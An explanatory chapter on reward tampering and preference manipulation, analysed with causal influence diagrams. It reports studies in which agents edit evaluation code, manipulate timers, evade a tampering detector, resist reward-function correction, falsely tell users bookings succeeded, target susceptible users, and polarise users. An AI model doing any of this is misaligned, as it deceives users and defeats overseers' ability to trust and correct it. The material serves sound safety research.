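*Gaming* exploits a badly written reward function and leaves the whole process intact. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. Coding agents can both game and tamper. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a set of programming problems in which an agent can game the tests by writing the expected answers into its program, or tamper with them by editing the test files. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of longer coding tasks, some agents gamed the visible tests by memorising them in lookup tables. Removing the incentive to tamper does not prevent gaming, which has to be addressed by improving the reward function.

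Deciding what counts as tampering takes judgement. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by breaking a condition that users assume holds, such as that the agent leaves the source code and the feedback alone. Someone therefore has to say which part of the environment is the reward function and what influence on it is acceptable. Inputs raise a similar problem. It is usually fine for a robot to change its reward function's input by turning its head, but not by putting a picture in front of its camera, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering as pushing the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features outside its intended range.

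### The path through the reward function

Everitt and colleagues test each design on a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

The observed reward depends on two numbers, the reward per diamond in the goal area and the reward per rock there. They start with the wrong signs, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent steps onto the user's tile, the user corrects both. The agent can also flip the sign of either number by stepping on that number's tile. The user assumes that the agent will neither walk around the user nor visit these two tiles.

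In the diagram of an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the state. To represent tampering, add a chance node $F_t$ for the reward function in force at time $t$, so that the observed reward is $R_t = F_t(S_t)$. The next function, $F_{t+1}$, depends on the current one, the function the designers intend, the state and the agent's action. The designers want the agent to earn reward along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, by changing the state. The diagram also contains a path that they don't want:

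$$A_1 \to F_2 \to R_2$$

A path in the diagram leads from the decision to utility through the reward function, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that function. In a grid containing rocks and diamonds, a standard agent sets the reward for each type of object to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. Each rock it collects raises the observed reward by 1 and lowers the intended reward by 1.

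Everitt and colleagues look for objectives under which an agent gains nothing by tampering. They doubt that the obvious defence, isolating or encrypting the reward process, will keep working as agents become more capable.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem while designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was for the agent to evaluate every future state with the reward function it has now. At time $k$, a standard agent maximises the first of these sums, and Schmidhuber's agent maximises the second:

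$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} F_t(S_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} F_k(S_t)$$

Here $m$ is the last time step. $F_k$ is already in place when the agent acts, so the agent can't influence it. Later reward functions no longer have arrows into the rewards the agent is maximising, which removes the path $A_1 \to F_2 \to R_2$. Everitt and colleagues call this design current-reward-function optimisation.

The agent's goal can now change from one step to the next. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after an update, push them out. How it behaves before the update depends on whether it plans for the change in its goal.

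**Planning for the change.** Suppose the agent predicts that its next action will serve the next reward function. Its diagram treats each step as the decision of a separate agent with its own reward function, and contains the path

$$A_1 \to F_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

where $R_3$ is the reward that the *first* function gives to the third state. The agent can therefore gain by keeping its reward function as it is, so that its later actions continue to serve its present goal. In the grid, it avoids the user and both number tiles, and collects rocks. It never rewrites its reward function, but walking around the user still counts as tampering.

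Everitt and colleagues show that preserving the function is the only incentive this agent can have on it, under three assumptions:

- **Private:** the reward function affects the environment only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- **Uninformative:** the reward functions carry no extra information about how the environment will change. Otherwise, the agent might modify its function to see how the user reacts.
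- **State-based:** the reward for a time step depends on the state at that time, and not on which reward function is then in force.

The agent can instead ignore future changes to its reward function. It chooses each action as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions, even though they will actually follow whatever function is then in force. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used this idea to design agents that don't resist interruption. In the agent's diagram, $A_2$ no longer depends on $F_2$, so no path leads from a later reward function to the agent's reward. The agent therefore has no incentive to change the function or to preserve it. This result requires only the private and state-based assumptions, because the agent plans as if it would never observe later reward functions.

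In the grid, the agent's direct route to the rocks crosses the user's tile. The agent takes this route, the user corrects its reward function, and it collects diamonds. But the agent has no reason to seek correction either, so it would keep collecting rocks if the user were not in its way. Planning for changes to the reward function is useful when the function needs protection from accidents, but ignoring them is better when people may need to correct it.

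*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the general idea into a practical training method. When a new experience gives an unexpected reward, the method simulates two short training runs, one with the experience and one without. It scores the two policies using the agent's current estimates of reward, and discards the experience if the policy trained with it scores lower. If these estimates put each policy's value within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the simulated policy trained with an accepted experience is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the one trained without it.

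In one of their seven tasks, a version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary learners exploited the flaws in the seven tasks, while the filtered agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot-control tasks.

The method needs some initial experience without tampering. For rocks and diamonds, the agent got this in a version of the grid with no switch. In another gridworld, agents without such experience did no better than ordinary learners. Because the method protects what the agent already values, it can also entrench initial mistakes, as with the agent that avoids the user so it can keep collecting rocks. The filter was not always necessary, since freezing the initial estimates of reward worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

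### Learning a reward function the agent can't influence

An agent that evaluates everything with its current reward function has no reason to find out whether that function is right. Another approach treats people's feedback as evidence about what they want, and ensures that the agent's actions can't change the preferences it is trying to learn.

**Direct learning** treats the intended reward function as a hidden variable $F_*$, with arrows to every reward and to the data $D_t$ that the user provides. No arrow leads into $F_*$, so the agent can't tamper with it. One version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goal from that person's actions.

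The agent can still influence the reward through the data, along the path $A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. This path runs through the agent's next action, so the data affect the reward only through the agent's use of them. Falsifying the data would therefore only mislead the agent. If the data are private and the rewards don't depend on them directly, the agent's only incentive is to make the data more informative. If the intended reward function also doesn't affect the states, the data can be informative only about that function.

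In the grid, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It would not change its estimate based on information from a source it knew to be unreliable.

An incentive to learn about the task is mostly welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it could lead an agent to interrogate its user forcefully. The design also depends on a correct account of how the data relate to the intended reward. The agent never observes that reward, so it can't learn the relationship from experience, and the designers must specify it. They might assume that users act roughly rationally in pursuit of their goals, but that assumption doesn't describe how the data arise when the agent has corrupted them. If the account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

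Direct learning is also easy to program incorrectly. An agent that forms its best guess of $F_*$ from past data and then plans with that guess is judging the future by its present reward function, so it has no reason to visit the user. A direct learner has to work out what it would learn from following each plan it considers.

**Counterfactual reward functions.** Here the designers choose a fixed, safe policy that has little influence on the user. The agent then maximises the reward function that would have been in force if the safe policy had chosen all the actions. Its diagram is a twin network, with states from the actual world and reward functions from the hypothetical one:

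$$\sum_{t} \tilde{F}_t(S_t)$$

The agent's actions have no arrows into the hypothetical world, so they can't change $\tilde{F}_t$. Under the private, uninformative and state-based assumptions, the agent's only incentive to influence the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. Suppose the safe policy in the grid walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

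This design does not require designers to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward. If updates work the same way in both worlds, the agent can learn how they work from experience. However, it may ignore a real update that would not have happened under the safe policy, for example if the user changed their mind after seeing something the agent did.

Both kinds of learning can require a lot of computation, but they let the agent prepare for several possible reward functions, which may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this benefit with the openness to correction of an agent that ignores changes of goal. The agent would learn about its reward function but ignore the effects of any change to the learning process, so it would have no reason to stop a user from replacing a process that had started to cause problems.

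### False inputs

A second version of the grid illustrates input tampering. The agent sees only four tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the goal area that appear in this view. One tile adds a fake diamond to the view and another adds a fake rock, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. A standard agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

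Let $O_t$ be the observation, and let $C_t$ represent the relationship between the observation and what is really there. The offending path is

$$A_1 \to C_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

An agent has less incentive to falsify the reward function's observations if it also uses them to navigate, because false observations make planning harder. The incentive is stronger if the reward function has its own sensors.

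**History-based rewards.** One solution lets the reward depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far, so the reward function can check whether the agent has followed a particular policy. In the grid, it could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, walks right and then stops. Such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The path through $C_2$ remains in the diagram, but this function gives no reward for using it.

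The result is mainly theoretical, because anyone who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly. The function also doesn't prevent reward function tampering, since it no longer determines the reward once the agent has replaced it.

**Belief-based rewards.** Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward function should take the agent's beliefs about the environment as input. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can know that no diamond is there, so a reward function based on its beliefs won't reward it for the picture.

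This makes the predictive model that produces the beliefs a possible target for tampering. For example, two models might represent the same 90% confidence as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for one model would then encourage the opposite behavior under the other. The solution is again to have the agent judge its plans by the beliefs its current model would form. If the agent plans for later changes to the model, it may have an incentive to preserve the model, which could include resisting further training. If it ignores those changes, it has no incentive to influence the model, provided the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

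The reward function must also decode the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can exploit its errors by entering belief states that the function decodes wrongly. The observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The grid meets this condition because the agent's view starts out clear and the agent can clear it again. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model predict future observations.

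Opryshko and colleagues found the same requirement in a task where an agent waters tomatoes and a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. Their method prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when they gave it a model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes.

Except for history-based rewards, all these designs keep a variable off the path to reward in one of two ways. Some judge the future by the current version of the variable, such as the present reward function or predictive model. Others replace the variable with a hidden one that the agent can't affect, such as the intended reward function or its counterfactual version. Everitt and colleagues note in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that using the current version leads to changing goals and gives the agent no incentive to learn, while using a hidden variable requires the agent to infer it. With either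 method, the agent may still tamper as a side effect of its other actions.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that fits into ordinary deep reinforcement learning. A supervisor scores individual actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and training maximises the immediate score. Scoring actions this way does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper, because an action that corrupts the scores can raise its own score.

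Decoupled approval separates the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor evaluates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks for approval of the other, and training adjusts the policy using only the action it asked about.

Suppose a supervisor gives useful work a score of 1 and pressing a button a score of −1, but pressing the button adds 10 to the recorded score. In ordinary training, pressing the button is recorded as 9 and work as 1. With decoupling, if the policy currently chooses each action half of the time, the button adds 10 at half of the steps, whichever action the agent asks about. Work then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 4, so work is ahead by 2, as it would be without tampering.

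The general argument is similar. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of action $k$ in state $s$, and let $c_{s'}$ be the amount that tampering adds in the next state $s'$. When training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ by a policy gradient, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

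The corruption drops out because it is independent of $k$ and the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is zero.

This proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the approval for whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises approval for itself in particular, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. Supervisors may also find it harder to judge actions they never see carried out.

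The first tests took place in REALab, a simulated 3D environment that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. All feedback passes through objects that the agent can move. For example, the distance between two blocks stores the current score, so pushing a block changes the score. In the main task, the agent should collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to unlock the door to a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

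| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

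The last row gives a baseline in which disturbing the blocks brings no gain in reward, and decoupled approval with policy gradients matched it. Even without decoupling, approval reduced tampering considerably. Training for immediate approval gives the agent no reason to seek out the blocks, although it still used them when it came across them.

Punishing tampering worked badly. The researchers trained a neural network to detect it, and the detector flagged 98% of an existing tampering agent's episodes. But an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it by moving the two blocks alternately, a little at a time.

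These experiments are early evidence from a small, artificial setting. Each figure averages only a few training runs, and the approval scores came from a network already trained on the true rewards, not from people.

### Tampering by language-model agents

Agents built on language models now often work in the same files as the code that scores them. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) told agents to improve a test score on three machine learning tasks. The agents ran on two open models, TinyLlama and a larger Qwen model, and could edit the script that computed the score. They changed the evaluation code in about 50% of episodes, although nothing in their instructions told them to tamper with it. These edits follow the path $A_1 \to F_2 \to R_2$. When a protected copy of the script computed the score instead, no attempt succeeded, but running time rose by 25–31%.

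The study counts any edit to the main evaluation script as an attempt, so the agents may have made some edits out of confusion rather than strategy. The rate was one half for both models, but each figure combines two agent designs, so one design may account for most of the edits.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines published runs of systems that repeatedly rewrite the code around a language model, test each new version and keep those that do well. It also covers ScientistOne, an automated research system that doesn't rewrite its own code in this way.

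| System | Iterations with suspected tampering |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 85% |
| HyperAgents | 74% |
| DGM | 63% |
| ScientistOne | 30% |
| AFlow | 18% |

Many of the suspect edits lie on the path through the reward function. In HyperAgents, 59% of them were in the evaluation code, and in DGM, 30% were in the code that records results. Some edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. An early change to the evaluation code can raise every later score, so selecting high-scoring versions could preserve it even if no agent planned that far ahead.

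Besides reward tampering, Wang and colleagues include problems such as unauthorised access and missing records of where results came from in these rates. The auditor was itself a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In tests with planted edits, it found 75% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones.

Models have also tampered with inputs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites reports by the evaluator METR of models manipulating the timer used to assess them. This manipulation follows the path $A_1 \to C_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. The survey also compares two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where agents can exploit weaknesses in how their work is scored. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This suggests that training for reward makes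 such exploits more common, although the benchmark's definition includes gaming as well as tampering.

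## Incentives to change users' preferences and beliefs

Many systems get their reward from people, as clicks, ratings or approval. They can increase it by serving people better, but also by changing them. The numerical recommender does this when it agitates users to get more clicks. A recommender might also gain by making users' tastes more predictable, or by steering users towards interests it has more content for.

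### An assistant and its rater

Suppose that training rewards an AI assistant for the ratings users give its answers. The simplest diagram is a chain:

question → answer → user's belief → rating

The answer is the decision node, the rating is the utility node, and the arrow from the question to the answer is an information link. The user's belief covers both the topic and the quality of the answer. This belief lies on a directed path from the answer to the rating, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on it. Carey and colleagues mark the same incentive on human preferences in a diagram where recommended content affects preferences, which in turn affect reward.

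The recommender also has a direct path from posts to clicks, so its designers can hope to cut the path through users' opinions and keep the direct one. The assistant has no direct path from answers to ratings, because users can only rate an answer according to what they think of it. Clear explanations, flattery and convincing falsehoods all earn reward through the same path.

Which of these raises the rating most depends on what the user can check. The diagram can include a node for whether the answer is correct, with an arrow from the answer. If the user can test the answer, for example by running a piece of code, another arrow leads from correctness to the user's belief, and the assistant may get a higher rating by being correct. If the user can't test it, there is no path from correctness to the rating, so the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on correctness.

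### Longer and shorter horizons

A planning horizon is the number of steps whose rewards a system takes into account. Suppose today's posts don't affect a user's opinions until tomorrow. The path from today's posts through tomorrow's opinions to tomorrow's clicks ends at a utility node only if the system counts tomorrow's clicks as reward. Each further step in the horizon adds another utility node, and so more paths through the user's opinions.

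*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe them. At the time of each exposure, Bob would value the first at −100 and each later one at +100. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step therefore totals −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. For a system that maximises this total over three or more steps, the optimal policy is always to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

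Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for deterministic environments in which a system can change a person's preferences once and irreversibly. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than any the system could achieve without it, every optimal policy with a long enough horizon makes the change.

A short horizon blocks only influence that is rewarded later. The assistant can influence the user and be rewarded for it within one exchange. Clickbait also brings engagement immediately, so a recommender that ignores the future will choose it, whereas one with a longer horizon accounts for the engagement it loses when users become disillusioned. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

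### How training can restore an incentive

Designers may deliberately make a system short-sighted, but another part of the training process can undo this. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would discover that behavior given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. They built two small tests to see which training methods keep an incentive hidden.

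In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, a prediction above 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to make a later prediction easier. In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

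| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that cares only about its current reward should defect.

Learners that used ordinary gradient methods passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The rewards stayed the same, but large populations often failed both tests. An agent that happens to cooperate is better off at the next step, so it does well when the outer loop compares learners, even though its own updates push it towards defecting.

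Some populations failed even when the outer loop compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because an agent cooperating now probably also cooperated a step ago, so cooperation coincides with higher rewards. The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. In three of five runs, a short-sighted Q-learning agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

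A company could create an outer loop without meaning to. If it trains recommenders on immediate clicks but keeps whichever version has the most active users after a month, it selects for longer-term influence on users.

### Recommenders that polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) adds a node for the user's hidden interests to the diagram of a recommender that acts repeatedly. Recommendations affect these interests, which affect later engagement and therefore reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this path *user tampering*. A recommender exploits the path if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect interests.

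In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one of five simulated users, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. When users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 75%.

A Q-learning recommender learned to polarise every user except the centrist. It spent most of the first quarter of the session working out the user's leanings and most of the second quarter showing posts from the opposing side. In the second half, it mainly showed posts from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click. It used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on.

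Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, basing it loosely on social media research, so their results don't measure how strongly real people would react. The results do show that a standard algorithm can learn to exploit such an effect without an explicit model of users' interests. Repeated training runs converged on tampering even though it brought little extra benefit, since a simple policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then kept to the most successful source earned a similar reward.

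### Language models and susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a setup close to the assistant-and-rater diagram. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

In one setting, the assistant's attempt to book a ticket failed, but the user couldn't see this. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should make the trip. In another, users felt drawn to drugs, theft or violence and gave high ratings to replies that supported these urges, so the assistant learned to encourage them. Such behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had already undergone safety training.

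Few real people would reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. The descriptions portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or reliant on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on that cue.

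The diagram helps explain the targeting. A description of the user is an observation that carries information about which answer will get a high rating. It is therefore requisite, and the diagram admits a response incentive on the traits described. Paid raters are harder to target because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about them. Without such information, it can use only tactics that work on raters in general.

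Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

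Training over horizons of up to ten steps did not make the behavior significantly worse. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that long horizons are safe. When they let a trained model write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so it is unclear whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

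### Freezing the user's preferences

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate, frozen model of the user's original preferences. The model must exclude the effects of earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post individually.

Kasirzadeh and Evans considered whether other defences against reward tampering would also protect users. The guarantees for direct learning and counterfactual reward functions do not carry over, because a user's interests help determine what they click on next, which breaks the uninformative assumption. Freezing the preferences does not require this assumption, but the model goes out of date, so someone who became interested in politics on their own would still get few political posts.

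Frozen preferences may also be bad. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers build the model, the optimal policy keeps him one and draws him back if he starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Updating the model may not help, because Bob would express the same wishes again. Updates also create a new causal path from posts to opinions to the updated model to reward, which matters for any system whose horizon extends beyond the next update.

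Rewarding a system according to a user's initial preferences does not prevent it from changing those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he lived it. A system rewarded for satisfying his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet, which changes what he wants. The change is a side effect, because the influence diagram has no path from his later preferences to the system's reward, but every optimal policy produces it.

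### Which influence is legitimate

People's preferences change even without AI, and tutors and therapy chatbots exist partly to change people. A ban on all influence would therefore be too strict. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing.

This baseline shows whether a system has changed someone, but not whether the change was acceptable. The numbers in Bob's case would also fit other situations, including some in which the influence seems desirable. Choosing an acceptable objective therefore requires some moral judgement about the setting.

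Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences count:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what the person wanted before the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in preferences |
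| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
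| Privileged reward | One set that someone has judged correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Training an assistant on ratings resembles the final-reward objective, because users judge an answer after it has influenced them. The last objective in the table accepts a policy $\pi$ only if it does at least as well as inaction according to every set of preferences $\theta$ that the person could reach:

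$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

It then excludes any acceptable policy if another acceptable policy is better for some preferences and worse for none. This allows influence that all the person's possible selves would welcome. Bob's possible selves disagree, so only inaction meets the criterion.

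### Estimating and penalising shifts

An earlier proposal was to predict, before deploying a recommender, how it would change its users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to simulate how the users' preferences would develop under a new recommender.

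"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" also defines "safe shifts", which are preference changes that a designer has some reason to trust. One version keeps the user's initial preferences. Another uses the preferences the user would develop if they saw random recommendations, which roughly approximates having no recommender. The training objective adds the engagement value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences and under both of these alternatives.

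The researchers tested the method on simulated users who tend to adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. The figures below are for training and evaluation with full knowledge of how the users change:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
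| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its choices scored slightly below zero by users' initial preferences. The penalty greatly improved this score and reduced engagement by about 30%. It worked almost as well when the recommender trained only on simulated users from the learned model. That model overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's score by initial preferences (1.28 instead of −0.08), but still ranked the penalised one higher overall.

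The researchers chose a setting in which changing users would benefit the system, and their method relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The method may also penalise harmless changes, since a user who learns something worthwhile can develop preferences that differ from both of the shifts it treats as safe. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to remove the incentive to change preferences without adding one to preserve them, because people should remain free to respond to good arguments.

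### Evidence from deployed systems

Experiments on real feeds can show whether a system affects opinions, but an effect alone does not establish an incentive.

The results on opinions are mixed. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes two 2023 experiments on Meta's platforms. One reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources, and the other reduced reshared content. Neither made people's attitudes less polarised.

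In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. For example, users who switched became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no effect on which party people supported or on hostility between the parties.

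Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which may help explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found so little effect. Scimex's press summary, *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, points out that those studies could not show whether early exposure had already shaped people's views. On X, the algorithm also changed which accounts people followed, and Gauthier and colleagues found that this change persisted.

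This does not establish that X's algorithm increased engagement by changing users' opinions. Both changed, but one need not have caused the other. The algorithm would have an incentive to change opinions only if engagement would fall when the feed showed the same posts but users kept the opinions they would have had under the chronological feed. Finding no change in opinions would not rule out an incentive either, because the system may not have learned to act on it.

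There is stronger evidence that training on ratings changes an assistant's answers than that it changes users' beliefs. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues with real people, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. We would expect this from the assistant-and-rater diagram if users reward agreement, but the incident does not show how much the flattery changed their beliefs.

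## Path-specific objectives

Rewarding a recommender according to a frozen model of its users' preferences removes one unwanted path from its diagram. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalized this kind of repair. The method leaves the environment unchanged and changes the training objective, so that an action gets credit only for effects that don't pass through parts of the environment the designers want the agent to leave alone.

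### Delicate and stable state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are a plausible example.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, or designers may not trust themselves to write one down. A reward may be unenforceable, for example when the delicate state is the reward function itself and the modified function no longer penalizes the agent for changing it. The law may also forbid influencing the state. For example, a trading system that deliberately moves a market price may be manipulating the market. Or the designers may want the system to keep to a role, as judges do when they apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

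Removing an agent's incentive to control a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. A puzzle box is both manipulable and stable, because it opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet.

### Counting only some paths

The method relies on path-specific effects, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) introduced with medical and legal examples. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and aspirin changes how well the drug works. A manufacturer who could eliminate the headaches would want to know whether the drug would still work. To find out, the manufacturer needs to switch off the path from drug to headache and leave everything else alone. Fixing everyone's aspirin at one dose wouldn't do this, because people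 also take aspirin for other reasons.

To define such an effect, choose a default value for the cause and decide which arrows may transmit a change from that default. Each variable $V$ then gets a modified function:

$$f^*_V = f_V\big(\mathrm{pa}_V^{\text{open}},\ \overline{\mathrm{pa}}_V^{\text{blocked}},\ \varepsilon_V\big)$$

In the modified model, each open arrow passes on its parent's value in that model, while each blocked arrow passes on the value its parent would have had under the default, with the same background factors. The path-specific effect is the difference that the change makes to the outcome in this model.

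Farquhar and colleagues split the state at each step into a delicate part $Z_t$ and a robust part $S_t$. They block the arrows into later delicate states from the agent's actions and from the robust state. For an action $a$ and a default action $\bar a$, the objective is then, up to a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

This is the expected utility of taking $a$ if the delicate state developed as it would have after $\bar a$. Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow later. In the modified graph, no directed path leads from the action to the delicate state, so the agent cannot have an instrumental control incentive on it. The agent can still observe the delicate state and respond to it.

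In the numerical recommender, suppose the user's opinion is the delicate state and the apolitical post is the default. The polarising post now scores 0.30, because its score is calculated for calm users, and the apolitical post scores 0.50. The recommender therefore switches to the apolitical post, and its actual click rate falls from 0.78 to 0.50 expected clicks per user.

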